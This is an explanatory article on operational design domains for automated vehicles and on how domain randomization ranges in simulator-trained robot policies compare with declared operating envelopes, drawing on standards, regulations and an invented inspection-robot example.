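# Operational design domains and randomization ranges as statements of where a trained policy may be used

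## Simulator training and statements of where a machine may operate

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a maker has specifically designed an automated system to function. The term is used mostly in automated driving, where a manufacturer might state that a shuttle drives itself on certain streets, in daylight and below a certain speed. For robots that learned to move in a simulator, the randomization ranges are a little like such a statement. Engineers vary the simulated friction, mass, delays and other quantities over these ranges during training, so the ranges show which physical conditions the training covered. They are usually recorded in a configuration file or in code. Engineers wrote them to make the training work, and the person who later decides where the robot may walk may never have read them.

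### Policies and simulators

A policy is the trained controller that turns sensor readings into actions. For a walking robot, the inputs include joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed an operator has commanded. The actions are usually target joint angles, or a few numbers from which those angles are computed. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, that takes in 66 numbers and puts out six, a hundred times a second. The six adjust body height, step length, foot clearance and other features of the gait. A second network converts them into joint angles, and a faster control loop drives the motors towards those angles.

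Engineers train such a policy with reinforcement learning instead of writing its inner workings by hand. The policy tries actions, a formula called the reward scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Liu and colleagues chose a reward that adds points for matching the commanded speed and subtracts points for slipping feet, wasted energy and abrupt movements.

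This takes a lot of practice. Each round of adjustment in their training used 98,304 time steps of experience, 24 from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or about sixteen minutes of walking at a hundred time steps a second. One graphics card ran all the robots at once. A single physical robot would need sixteen minutes to supply the data for each round, would spend much of the early training on the ground, and would need somebody to pick it up. In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues grant that engineers could in principle collect the data on a real robot, but judge that this would take too much time and too many resources to scale up. Simulation is also safer, and it lets engineers repeat an experiment exactly, which physical robots do not.

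When the score is good enough, the engineers copy the simulator-trained policy onto the real machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. This has worked well enough to become ordinary practice. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists examples such as four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races.

### Why every simulator is wrong

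A simulator uses a simplified model of physics to compute what would happen next. Real materials deform under load, and friction changes with the speed at which two surfaces slide over each other. Computing these effects in full for even one rubber foot pressing on one patch of concrete would take far too long, so most simulators use a handful of contact points and a simple friction rule instead.

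Other errors come from what the model leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues give the battery as an example. The torque that a motor can deliver depends on battery voltage, which sags under load and varies with the temperature and age of the cells. Engineers rarely model this, so a real robot that accelerates hard may have less torque available than the simulated one did. Other omissions include joint wear, play that develops in the gears, motor heating, delays in commands reaching the motors, and data packets that sometimes fail to arrive.

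Even a careful engineer can list and correct only some of a simulator's errors. Some quantities are hard to measure and drift after measurement. Others are inside components that the robot's builder did not make. For example, the firmware between the policy and the motor often contains filters and protective limits, and the vendor usually restricts access to it. Muratore and colleagues add that even a simulator with very accurately measured parameters remains an approximation. They report a consensus that more accuracy alone will not close the distance between simulation and reality, which roboticists call the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that the singular is misleading, because the gap consists of many separate discrepancies with separate causes. An engineer knows about some of these discrepancies, suspects others and is unaware of the rest.

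These errors matter more in training than in animation because the reward measures only what happens in the simulator. A gait that works only because of a flaw in the contact model can therefore score as well as a sound one. Muratore and colleagues cite an early hypothesis that the best solutions in simulation often depend on the phenomena that the simulator reproduces badly. They also note that simulators tend to underestimate friction, so the resulting policy may issue motor commands too weak to start the real robot moving. Wrong parameter values can also make the real system unstable, which is dangerous for anyone nearby.

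Domain randomization is the most popular way to help a policy cope with differences between simulator and reality. Engineers train the policy in a simulator and repeatedly redraw the simulator's parameters from distributions they choose. One simulated robot might walk on a slippery floor with weak motors, and the next on a grippy floor with a heavy load. The policy must do well across all these variations, so a trick that works only at one particular value of friction doesn't help. Engineers hope that reality will then behave like another of the variations.

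Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given policy does in one and in the other. Domain randomization is meant to shrink the performance gap, on the assumption that the reality gap will remain. The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to work in 1995 by Jakobi and others, who added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors and so achieved what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer.

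In practice the ranges are short pieces of code. An example in *Domain randomization*, part of the documentation for the current simulator Genesis World, loads a Go2 and multiplies the friction of each body part by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and its mass by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. It also shifts the part's centre of mass by up to 5 cm along each axis. The advice on choosing such numbers is that engineers should randomize what they cannot measure, centre each range on their best estimate, and make it wide enough to cover their uncertainty. A wide range for a quantity they already know only makes the task harder to learn. This advice covers what engineers do not know about the robot and its contacts, but does not tell them to record where the robot will later work.

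Muratore and colleagues remark that the details of randomization are crucial yet "rarely discussed". Some recent papers print their ranges, typically in a table near the back, but readers still have to work out where each number came from. In *KiRAS* (2026), a paper on teaching skills to four-legged robots, the simulated delay between command and movement ranges from 0 to 15 milliseconds. The upper limit comes from how the simulation divides time, not from the slowest response measured on a real motor. The delay has to fit within one control period of four simulation steps, and each step lasts 5 milliseconds.

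### Why makers of automated vehicles say where their systems work

Automated vehicles raise a similar difficulty, because nobody can test a driving system on every road, in every kind of weather, and with every combination of other road users. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), a study of European vehicle law, starts from the point that no laboratory can fully verify how such a system will behave in real conditions, although older certification methods assumed that one could. Regulators responded in part by letting a manufacturer state where its vehicle drives and show that it is safe there, instead of requiring proof that it is safe everywhere.

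In the United States this began as advice in 2017, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration encouraged companies to define and document the ODD of each automated driving system they tested or deployed on public roads. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, notes that most later international documents reused this wording.

In Europe, declaring an operational design domain (ODD) became a condition of approval. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle must submit an information document whose description of the driving system begins with the entry "Operational design domain/Boundary conditions". The document must also explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe when conditions would exceed the ODD. The regulation's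 definition of unreasonable risk also depends on the declared domain, because it compares the automated vehicle with a human-driven one in comparable situations inside the ODD. In a 2026 amendment, the Commission extended the term to automated valet parking, which had applied to "predefined parking facilities" and now applies to parking within an ODD.

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must specify the types of road, weather, speeds, areas or hours in which the system can work, and must prevent it from switching on outside those limits, according to *Autos sin conductor*, an article in the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio. They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Simulation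 may supply part of that evidence, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

A declared domain does not establish that a vehicle is safe inside it. Eriksson argues that the European framework approves vehicles without resolving this uncertainty and moves much of the testing onto public roads. Regulators and manufacturers then keep adjusting the rules and technology after the vehicle is on sale, with the public as subjects of the experiment. Still, a regulator, fleet operator or court can hold the manufacturer to a written ODD.

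These rules cover road vehicles. They do not apply to a walking robot in a chemical plant, although its makers cannot test it on every floor either.

### An invented inspection robot

The following example is invented. A company sells a four-legged robot that walks round industrial sites and inspects equipment. Its engineers trained the walking policy in a simulator with domain randomization, and their randomization configuration, the file that holds the ranges and the instructions for drawing values from them, contains these settings:

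| Simulated quantity | Setting during training |
|---|---|
| Floor friction (coefficient) | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Added payload | 0 to 5 kg |
| Motor strength | 90 to 110% of nominal |
| Action delay | 0 to 20 ms |
| Sideways pushes | up to 0.5 m/s |
| Floor shape | always flat |

The friction coefficient is the sideways force a foot can bear before it slips, divided by the force pressing it to the ground, so a lower number means a more slippery floor. Action delay is the time between the policy's command and the motor's response. The pushes are in metres per second because the simulator instantly changes the speed of the robot's body instead of modelling a collision with a person or a trolley. The last row is the only one without a range, because every simulated robot walked on a level surface.

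The numbers are close to those in published work. Liu and colleagues varied friction from 0.40 to 1.25, motor strength from 90 to 110%, and the Go2's body mass by −1 to +2 kg. *ODYSSEY* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots that also carry an arm, varied body mass by up to 5 in either direction, presumably in kilograms, and pushed the robot by up to 0.5 along both horizontal axes. *KiRAS*, which used the small research robot Solo-8, made much smaller changes, with pushes of at most 0.1 m/s every five seconds and a payload change of at most 0.5 kg. Friction went up to 2.0 in *ODYSSEY*, against 1.25 in the other two papers. Competent teams evidently choose different ranges, and a buyer could not guess them from watching a four-legged robot walk well in a demonstration.

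Suppose the company has delivered the robot, and a site manager wants it to carry a 4 kg gas detector across a hall where the floor is wet after cleaning. The manager asks the supplier's representative whether this is allowed. The sales brochure gives only battery life and top speed, and the manual gives no payload limit for wet floors. The only written information that bears on the question is the table above, in a training file that the manager has never seen and the representative may not know exists. The table gives payload in kilograms, which the manager could compare with the detector's weight, but it describes the floor by a friction coefficient, and the manager knows only that the floor is wet.

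Somebody could print the table and hand it over. Can a randomization configuration serve as a declared envelope, meaning a written, versioned statement of the conditions in which an operator may deploy a given policy? If the ranges stay undeclared in the training code, what do the manager, the supplier and anyone who later investigates a fall lose?

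## What an operational design domain states

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines an ODD as the conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function." SAE International is an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles. The conditions may include limits on weather, place and time of day. They may also require some things to be present on the road, such as lane markings, or absent from it, such as pedestrians.

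One of SAE International's examples is a driverless vehicle that can operate only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD covers daytime driving inside the port and on the roads of one prescribed route. Anyone with a map, a clock and a view of the speedometer could tell whether either vehicle was inside its ODD without knowing how the vehicle works.

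The definition concerns what a system is designed to do and does not include the word "safely", so a vehicle can be inside its ODD and still drive badly. Showing that it is safe there requires separate evidence. SAE International takes a similar view of its automation levels, which manufacturers assign to express what they intended a feature to do. No set of tests could verify a level conclusively, and a feature does not automatically lose its level because it performs poorly on some road.

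### Why an automation level needs an ODD

The levels run from 0, no automation, to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a feature steers, controls the speed or does both, while a driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 and 5 systems need no such person. A Level 5 system also has no ODD limits and can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

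A level specifies how driving is divided between the human and the system, but not where or when the system can be used. SAE International treats the level and the ODD as independent and holds that an accurate description of any feature at Levels 1 to 4 must give both. Its example is airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades because their routes are fixed and physical barriers keep other traffic out. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads, among other traffic and in bad weather, is much harder to build, despite its lower level.

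Each feature has one ODD, which may contain many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet the design criteria at once. The vehicle on the military base is outside its ODD at 30 mph, even at noon and in the middle of the base. According to SAE International, a manufacturer may set limits for business reasons as well as technical ones, such as expected revenue or its strategy for managing risk, so an outsider who reads that a vehicle does not operate at night cannot infer that it would fail at night.

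### What happens at the edge

An ODD exit occurs when a running system's operating conditions go from inside its ODD to outside it. Makers of Level 3 and Level 4 features must design them to monitor their own limits and prevent them from switching on outside those limits. Some conditions change quickly, however, and SAE International says in a note to the definition that a brief change need not count as an exit.

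One example is a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature steers by other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead, until they reappear. Shortly afterwards the lines disappear again for longer, and the feature asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. The system determines when the change is serious enough to require this request. A reader who knows only that the ODD requires "clearly visible lane lines" therefore cannot predict how long a stretch without them will trigger it.

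The response to an exit is called the fallback, and it depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, the system should detect that it is about to exceed its limits and issue the request early enough for the person to respond. It keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person may then drive on by hand, since a road outside the automated feature's ODD may still be fit for a human driver. If the car cannot continue, the person brings it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Some vehicles have a separate function that stops the car in its lane and turns on the hazard lamps if the person does not respond.

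A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. For example, a Level 4 motorway feature may approach the end of the motorway while the only occupant is asleep. The system may sound an alert, but if nobody takes over, it has to perform the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It might pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lamps and call for help. In other circumstances it might return to its depot or stop where it is.

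The system may be driving outside its ODD while it carries out these manoeuvres. SAE International permits this temporarily, and it is hard to see how a fallback could work otherwise, because a vehicle that meets unexpected fog must drive through some of it to stop. A developer who excludes a condition must still make sure the vehicle can cope with it long enough to stop.

### A vocabulary for the conditions

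J3016 gives little detail on how to write the conditions down. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supplies a vocabulary for this in *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023). It divides the conditions into three groups and treats them all as equally important.

| Group | What it covers | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location: zones, roads and their surfaces, junctions, bridges, signs | Motorways only |
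| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, data connections | Rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Speed up to 70 km/h |

A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it moves, because its location does not change. The condition of the vehicle's internal parts is not in the table; ISO covers it in an annex under a different name, operational design conditions.

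Each group branches into finer attributes, and developers may choose how much detail to specify. If a developer writes only "rainfall", the ODD includes every kind of rainfall listed under that heading. A developer whose system can handle only light rain has to state the limit, which in ISO's example is less than 2.5 mm per hour. Developers may also add attributes, provided that they say how to measure them. *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, gives further examples and rules of grammar. The automotive standards association ASAM has developed a machine-readable format, OpenODD.

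In *Defining the operating environment*, Richard Hawkins of the University of York advises engineers who must justify the safety of such vehicles to begin with a coarse description of the whole environment and then refine the parts where detail turns out to affect the vehicle. An ODD that describes everything in fine detail may become too large to work with. Published vocabularies help engineers notice what they have left out, but they cannot guarantee that a description is complete.

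### Listing what is permitted or what is excluded

A developer can draw the boundary by listing either the permitted conditions or the excluded ones. The two methods differ in how they treat a condition nobody thought of. Suppose the manual for the invented inspection robot permitted only dry, level concrete. A patch of spilled hydraulic oil would be outside the envelope, even if nobody writing the manual had considered oil. If the manual instead excluded only ice and loose gravel, the same patch would be inside.

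Actual ODDs mix the two methods. ISO allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. Under its rule for zones, such as ports or school zones, a developer who names one includes everything inside it "unless explicitly excluded". Naming a port is quick, but it also includes the port's cranes, rail crossings and night shifts.

A developer may also leave a subject out of an ODD entirely. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, describes a permissive assumption, under which an ODD that does not mention road types permits all of them. He gives two reasons why an ODD might not mention smoke, for example. The vehicle's sensors may work perfectly well in smoke, so the developer has no need to mention it, or the vehicle may be unable to detect smoke. The permissive assumption allows the vehicle to operate in smoke in both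 cases, although in the second the developer may not know how smoke would affect it. Shakeri acknowledges that stricter assumptions are possible.

Engineers use the ODD to decide what to test and to judge whether their data cover enough conditions. Hawkins points out that if the ODD omits an important condition, engineers may never examine it, and that the vehicle may then meet a hazard nobody anticipated.

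### The domain, the site and the moment

An ODD belongs to a system. ISO distinguishes it from the target operational domain, which is the conditions where someone intends to use the system, and from the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

The inspection robot's supplier would write the ODD. The target operational domain would be the hall over a whole year, including evenings when cleaners wet the floor and weeks when a maintenance crew leaves hoses on it. The current operational domain might be a wet floor at ten past six on a Tuesday, with the robot halfway across. The site manager's question about the gas detector is about whether the hall fits the ODD. Once the robot is walking, it or somebody watching it has to compare the ODD with the floor's current condition.

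ISO is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is larger. It states that the target domain will often contain more than the ODD, and shortly afterwards that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the whole target domain. Either can happen. If the ODD covers everything at the site, conditions there will not take the vehicle outside it. If the site is broader, ISO calls for measures to reduce the resulting risk. It also acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover every occurrence at a real site, so it wants developers to define the boundary objectively and build in a fallback for when the vehicle leaves the ODD.

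A car at motorway speed needs time to hand over control or find a shoulder, so checking conditions only after they have changed can be too late. ISO therefore calls for monitoring that forecasts an approaching boundary early enough to act. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do this monitoring instead of the vehicle.

### An ODD as a set

Ordinary wording can be misunderstood. Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center, complains that SAE International's definition uses terms such as "operating condition" and "restriction" without defining them, and that it does not relate the ODD to the wider world in which vehicles drive. He proposes defining that world first and then defining the ODD as a part of it.

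He begins with a list of attributes $A_1, \dots, A_n$, such as road type or speed. Each attribute $A_i$ has a set $D_i$ of possible values. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values:

$$\mathrm{OD} = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

An ODD specification is a logical formula that is either true or false of each combination. The ODD is the set of combinations for which it is true:

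$$\mathrm{ODD} = \{\, x \in \mathrm{OD} : \mathrm{Spec}(x) = \text{true} \,\}$$

Shakeri's example is a system that may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Road type has three possible values (motorway, regional and rural), the presence of a pedestrian has two, and speed is a number. The specification joins three statements with "and":

$$(\text{road} = \text{motorway}) \wedge (\text{pedestrian} = \text{false}) \wedge (\text{speed} < 60)$$

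A car at 50 km/h on an empty motorway is inside the operational design domain. If a pedestrian steps onto the carriageway, the second statement becomes false and the car is outside the domain, although its speed and the road have not changed. On this account, monitoring means checking whether the specification is true of the current operational domain as the sensors measure it. The example also shows why precision matters, since most people would take "up to 60 km/h" to include a car doing exactly 60, but the formula excludes it.

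The formula can also express conditions that depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but the "and" and "not" of his grammar are enough for this one:

$$(\text{speed} \le 70) \wedge \neg(\text{rain} \wedge \text{speed} > 40)$$

A speed of 60 km/h is inside the ODD in dry weather but outside it in rain. Two separate entries, one permitting speeds up to 70 km/h and one permitting rain, would allow 60 km/h in the rain. A list with one range per attribute cannot state this ODD correctly unless it also records how the permitted speed depends on rain.

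Time is harder to handle because the specification for the motorway feature becomes false as soon as the lane lines fade, but SAE International does not necessarily count a brief fade as an exit. Shakeri recognises that his account does not yet cover periods when a statement is unfulfilled. One possible remedy, based on one of ISO's examples, is to make duration an attribute. A developer could include heavy rain for up to two minutes, so that longer periods would be outside the domain. A similar limit for faded lane lines would let an outsider predict when the feature would disengage.

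### Making an exclusion safe

According to Hawkins, once engineers have defined the limits of an ODD, they must demonstrate that the vehicle can drive safely within those limits, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a driver. If they cannot show this, they may have to restrict the ODD further.

*Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is a standard from the American safety organisation UL for assembling such a demonstration for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition appeared in March 2023, and the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed it as the most recent in June 2026. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) combine UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a standard on the design and validation of automated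 driving, because they consider the traditional automotive safety standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5.

UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or design. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the case has to show that a product is safe "in a specified environment". For an automated vehicle, the ODD specifies that environment, and the rest of the argument depends on it. For example, evidence gathered only on dry motorways does not by itself support a claim that the vehicle is safe on wet ones.

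UL gives developers long lists of topics that they must consider. The vehicle does not have to handle all of them, and a developer can often exclude a difficult one from the ODD. The developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the ODD, and the dispatcher presumably keeps the vehicles in when snow is forecast. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the safety case must still cover snow that begins while a vehicle is on the road. The developer first argues that the vehicle can end its journey by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Stopping there adds risk, since other drivers may run into a stationary vehicle on a slippery road. So the developer also argues, with evidence, that snow is rare enough where the vehicles operate for the added risk of occasional stops to be acceptable.

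The second part of the argument depends on the local climate as much as on the vehicle. If the operator moves the same vehicle, with the same software and ODD, to a city where unforecast snow is common, the argument no longer holds.

UL's other example concerns unpaved roads without lane markings. Their locations are fixed, so the developer can argue that the vehicle's map and electronic boundaries will keep it off them. But a paved road can lose its markings overnight when a crew resurfaces it, and traffic may continue to use it. The developer has to argue that the exclusion covers such roads too, which means identifying them quickly. The safety of the exclusion then depends on whoever updates the map. UL calls the thing under assessment an "item" instead of a "vehicle" because safety may rest on infrastructure, services and support processes outside the vehicle.

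A supplier who excluded wet floors from the inspection robot's envelope would face both problems. Cleaning follows a timetable, so the site could keep the robot out of the hall on cleaning evenings, as long as somebody told the robot's operator when the timetable changed. Leaks are unpredictable, so the supplier would need evidence that the robot can stop without falling over if it steps onto a wet patch, and some idea of how often this would happen at the site.

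UL also does not assume that a vehicle will operate in orderly surroundings. One of its situations is an open farm field used for overflow parking, with no markings or attendants, and with cows and hay bales scattered about. A developer whose vehicle needs a structured environment must explicitly disclaim fields like this. Under Shakeri's permissive assumption, a developer who forgot to mention fields would have permitted them. UL's rule is more useful to a reviewer, who can ask to see the disclaimer and the argument for it.

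### What makes it a declaration

A list of conditions becomes a declaration when other people can hold its author to it, which requires that they can recognise the conditions. ISO wants the driver or dispatcher to understand the ODD so that they can take its limits into account. A dispatcher can look up rainfall in millimetres per hour, and a driver can see whether it is dark. The inspection robot's site manager would need an entry about wet floors.

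Under J3016, the manufacturer determines a feature's ODD and defines its proper use. ISO gives the task to the developer, but others may write ODDs too. For example, a city council that wants to buy a shuttle service can specify in its procurement documents the conditions in which the shuttle must work. The council is then responsible for describing its streets correctly, and the developer is responsible for the claim that the shuttle was designed for them.

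With both descriptions in writing, people can contest the ODD before anybody is hurt. ISO recommends that the developer compare the ODD with the stakeholders' requirements before deployment. The council can object that its streets flood every autumn and that the ODD excludes standing water. The reasoning behind the ODD may be harder to question. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, developers do not have to show their safety case to the public or to any third party. An assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, without disclosing the contents of the safety case. The council could therefore learn that an argument about snow exists and conforms to the standard, but not how much snow the developer assumed. UL also leaves open how much risk society should accept, so two parties who agree on the facts about snow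 could still disagree about whether the vehicle's risk is acceptable.

Leaving the ODD has technical consequences at Levels 3 and 4, where the system must respond with a request to take over or with a fallback of its own. J3016 itself imposes no requirements, so any legal consequences come from elsewhere, such as the European approval rules. Consequences are weakest at Levels 1 and 2, where the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch a feature on, and the ODD may be only a paragraph in the owner's manual that the driver has not read.

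## What a randomization range states

The inspection robot's training file gives floor friction values of 0.4 and 1.0. Their meaning depends on how the simulator draws values between them, and especially on the quantity the training algorithm is designed to maximise.

### The objective

Engineers collect the quantities they vary into a list, or vector, written $\xi$ (xi). For the inspection robot, one draw of $\xi$ might be a friction coefficient of 0.62, a payload of 3.1 kg, motors at 97% of nominal strength and a delay of 12 ms. Each draw gives a slightly different simulated world. In reinforcement learning, such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. Changing $\xi$ changes these probabilities, so a leg movement that carries the robot forward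 at a friction of 0.9 may make it slip at 0.4. The simulator is therefore a family of MDPs, $\mathcal{M}(\xi)$, one for each value of $\xi$.

The engineers also choose a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over this family. Muratore and colleagues define the aim of training as the highest average score over draws from it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi_\theta,\, \xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]\right], \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta J(\theta)$$

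In the formula, the robot is in state $s_t$ at time step $t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third of its full value. The sum of the discounted rewards over the $T$ steps of an episode is the return. Chance partly determines the robot's path $\tau$, so the inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the paths that the policy $\pi_\theta$ would produce in one world. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over worlds. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and $\theta^*$ for the setting with the highest average, which training usually only approximates.

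In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) used this objective to train a controller that damps vibration in a car's shafts and gears. They write that the distribution specifies "the range of variations against which robustness is sought". The range records an aim, so somebody still has to test whether the policy achieved it. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomization can make a policy more robust when the real system lies within or near the trained variations, but does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions.

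Because $J$ is an average, a policy can score well without working across the whole range. If the simulator draws friction uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, a tenth of the draws fall between 0.40 and 0.46. A policy that fell over at once on all those floors and walked perfectly on the others would still earn about nine-tenths of the possible return. Training favours a gait that can walk on the slippery floors only if the return gained there exceeds any return lost on the others.

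The end points of a range also don't show how often the simulator samples each part of it. Uniform sampling is common, but *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that keeps the ranges fixed and samples more often from values where the policy behaves differently than in a reference simulation. In one test, a simulated lunar lander's engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, and weak engines made landing harder. Late in training, the method concentrated on weak engines. A policy trained with uniform sampling would have the same stated range but less practice with weak engines.

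Separate ranges give even less information about combinations of parameters. According to Muratore and colleagues, the vast majority of methods draw each parameter independently. For the inspection robot, one draw in 10,000 would then combine the most slippery tenth of floors, the heaviest tenth of payloads, the weakest tenth of motors and the longest tenth of delays.

Independent draws can also produce physically impossible combinations. Static friction, which holds a resting foot in place, is at least as large as the dynamic friction on a sliding foot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) explains that the standard routine in Isaac Lab, a robot-training toolkit from Nvidia, draws the two coefficients separately, then lowers the dynamic one to the static value wherever it is higher. If both came from the same range, the two coefficients would end up equal in half of all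 draws, which nobody could tell from the ranges alone.

Engineers usually draw $\xi$ at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. Muratore and colleagues remark that this habit has no rigorous theoretical justification, only a practical one. If the simulator changed the sizes of stacked cubes at every time step, for example, the cubes would lose contact or overlap, and the stack would seem to move by itself. For the inspection robot, one draw per episode gives each simulated floor the same friction everywhere. A floor with a friction of 0.9 and a wet patch at 0.4 never occurs in training, even though both values are inside the range.

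### Three kinds of randomized quantity

A randomization configuration mixes quantities that describe the robot's surroundings or the robot itself with others that describe neither.

| Kind of quantity | The inspection robot's settings | What the setting describes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the world | Floor friction, floor shape | The floor |
| Condition of the machine | Payload, motor strength, action delay | The robot and its load |
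| Stand-in for unmodelled error | Sideways pushes | No particular place or state |

Only conditions of the world and the machine describe where a robot can be or what state it can be in. Someone at the site could measure the floor's friction or weigh the gas detector, and a technician could measure the motors.

The pushes don't belong with these, although people and trolleys do bump into robots. They make the policy practise recovering its balance, whatever later upsets it. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on a sprinting humanoid robot, changes the body's speed by up to 1.0 m/s in each horizontal direction every 5 to 10 seconds. *SSR* (2026), also on a humanoid, uses up to 0.4 m/s every 12 seconds. Nobody expects the real robot to be struck on such a schedule.

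A clearer case comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate the puzzle. Engineers can vary only the effects that their simulator includes. To prepare the policy for the rest, OpenAI's engineers blended its actions with those of a second neural network, whose internal numbers they drew at random for every episode:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

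The second network's influence ranges from none at $\alpha = 0$ to complete control at $\alpha = 1$. The engineers varied $\alpha$ like any other parameter, but a value of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any property of a real hand. They found that these random networks prepared the policy for other simulations better than opponents trained to defeat it, and attributed this to the greater variety of disturbances.

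Sensor noise is harder to classify. In the same work, part of the noise stayed constant for an episode and part changed at every step. The constant part resembles a badly calibrated sensor, which a real machine can have. *SSR* shifts the simulated camera by up to 1 cm and turns it by up to 1°, as a knock might. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), on a legged robot that explores mazes, perturbs the robot's estimate of its own position by up to 0.20 m, the size of one cell in the policy's memory. That limit apparently comes from the design of the software, so a buyer could not take it as the error of any positioning system.

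The name of a parameter does not settle its kind either. *Remember Where You Walk* lists gravity under "environment", next to ground friction. Gravity is almost the same everywhere on Earth, so its range presumably stands in for errors elsewhere in the model. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the engineers found that a humanoid robot's ankles were too stiff when they first tried the finished policy on hardware, so they made the simulated ground rougher. They did this to correct the ankles, but a later reader could easily infer from the roughness range that the robot was intended for uneven floors.

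### How engineers choose the ranges

Most ranges come from an engineer's judgement. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, observed that earlier researchers had chosen their distributions by hand, presumably using domain knowledge and trial and error. According to Mehta and colleagues, when a policy fails on the real robot, engineers adjust the ranges and try again, and may end up with arbitrary ranges without learning how these affect the policy's behaviour.

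Some choices in 2026 papers are just as informal. Yonezawa and colleagues set the range of every physical parameter, including vehicle mass and the play in the gears, to the nominal value plus or minus 50%, although these quantities are unlikely to be equally uncertain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) modified ranges from earlier work and selected the setting that gave better tracking of the commanded forward speed than a narrower and a wider one.

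The developers of the bicycle robot varied few parameters over wide intervals because this made tuning easier. They also report that varying the motor controllers' gains brought no clear benefit. An engineer may leave a quantity out of the configuration because varying it did not help in trials, so a buyer cannot tell from the omission whether the robot tolerates changes in that quantity.

Engineers can also start with system identification, in which they run the real robot, record its movements and look for the simulator parameters that best reproduce the recording. Muratore and colleagues note that engineers can also calculate how uncertain each estimate is and build a normal distribution from the result. The Genesis World documentation and the 2026 textbook both reserve randomization for the uncertainty that remains after measurement. The textbook also recommends including plausible dependencies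 between parameters.

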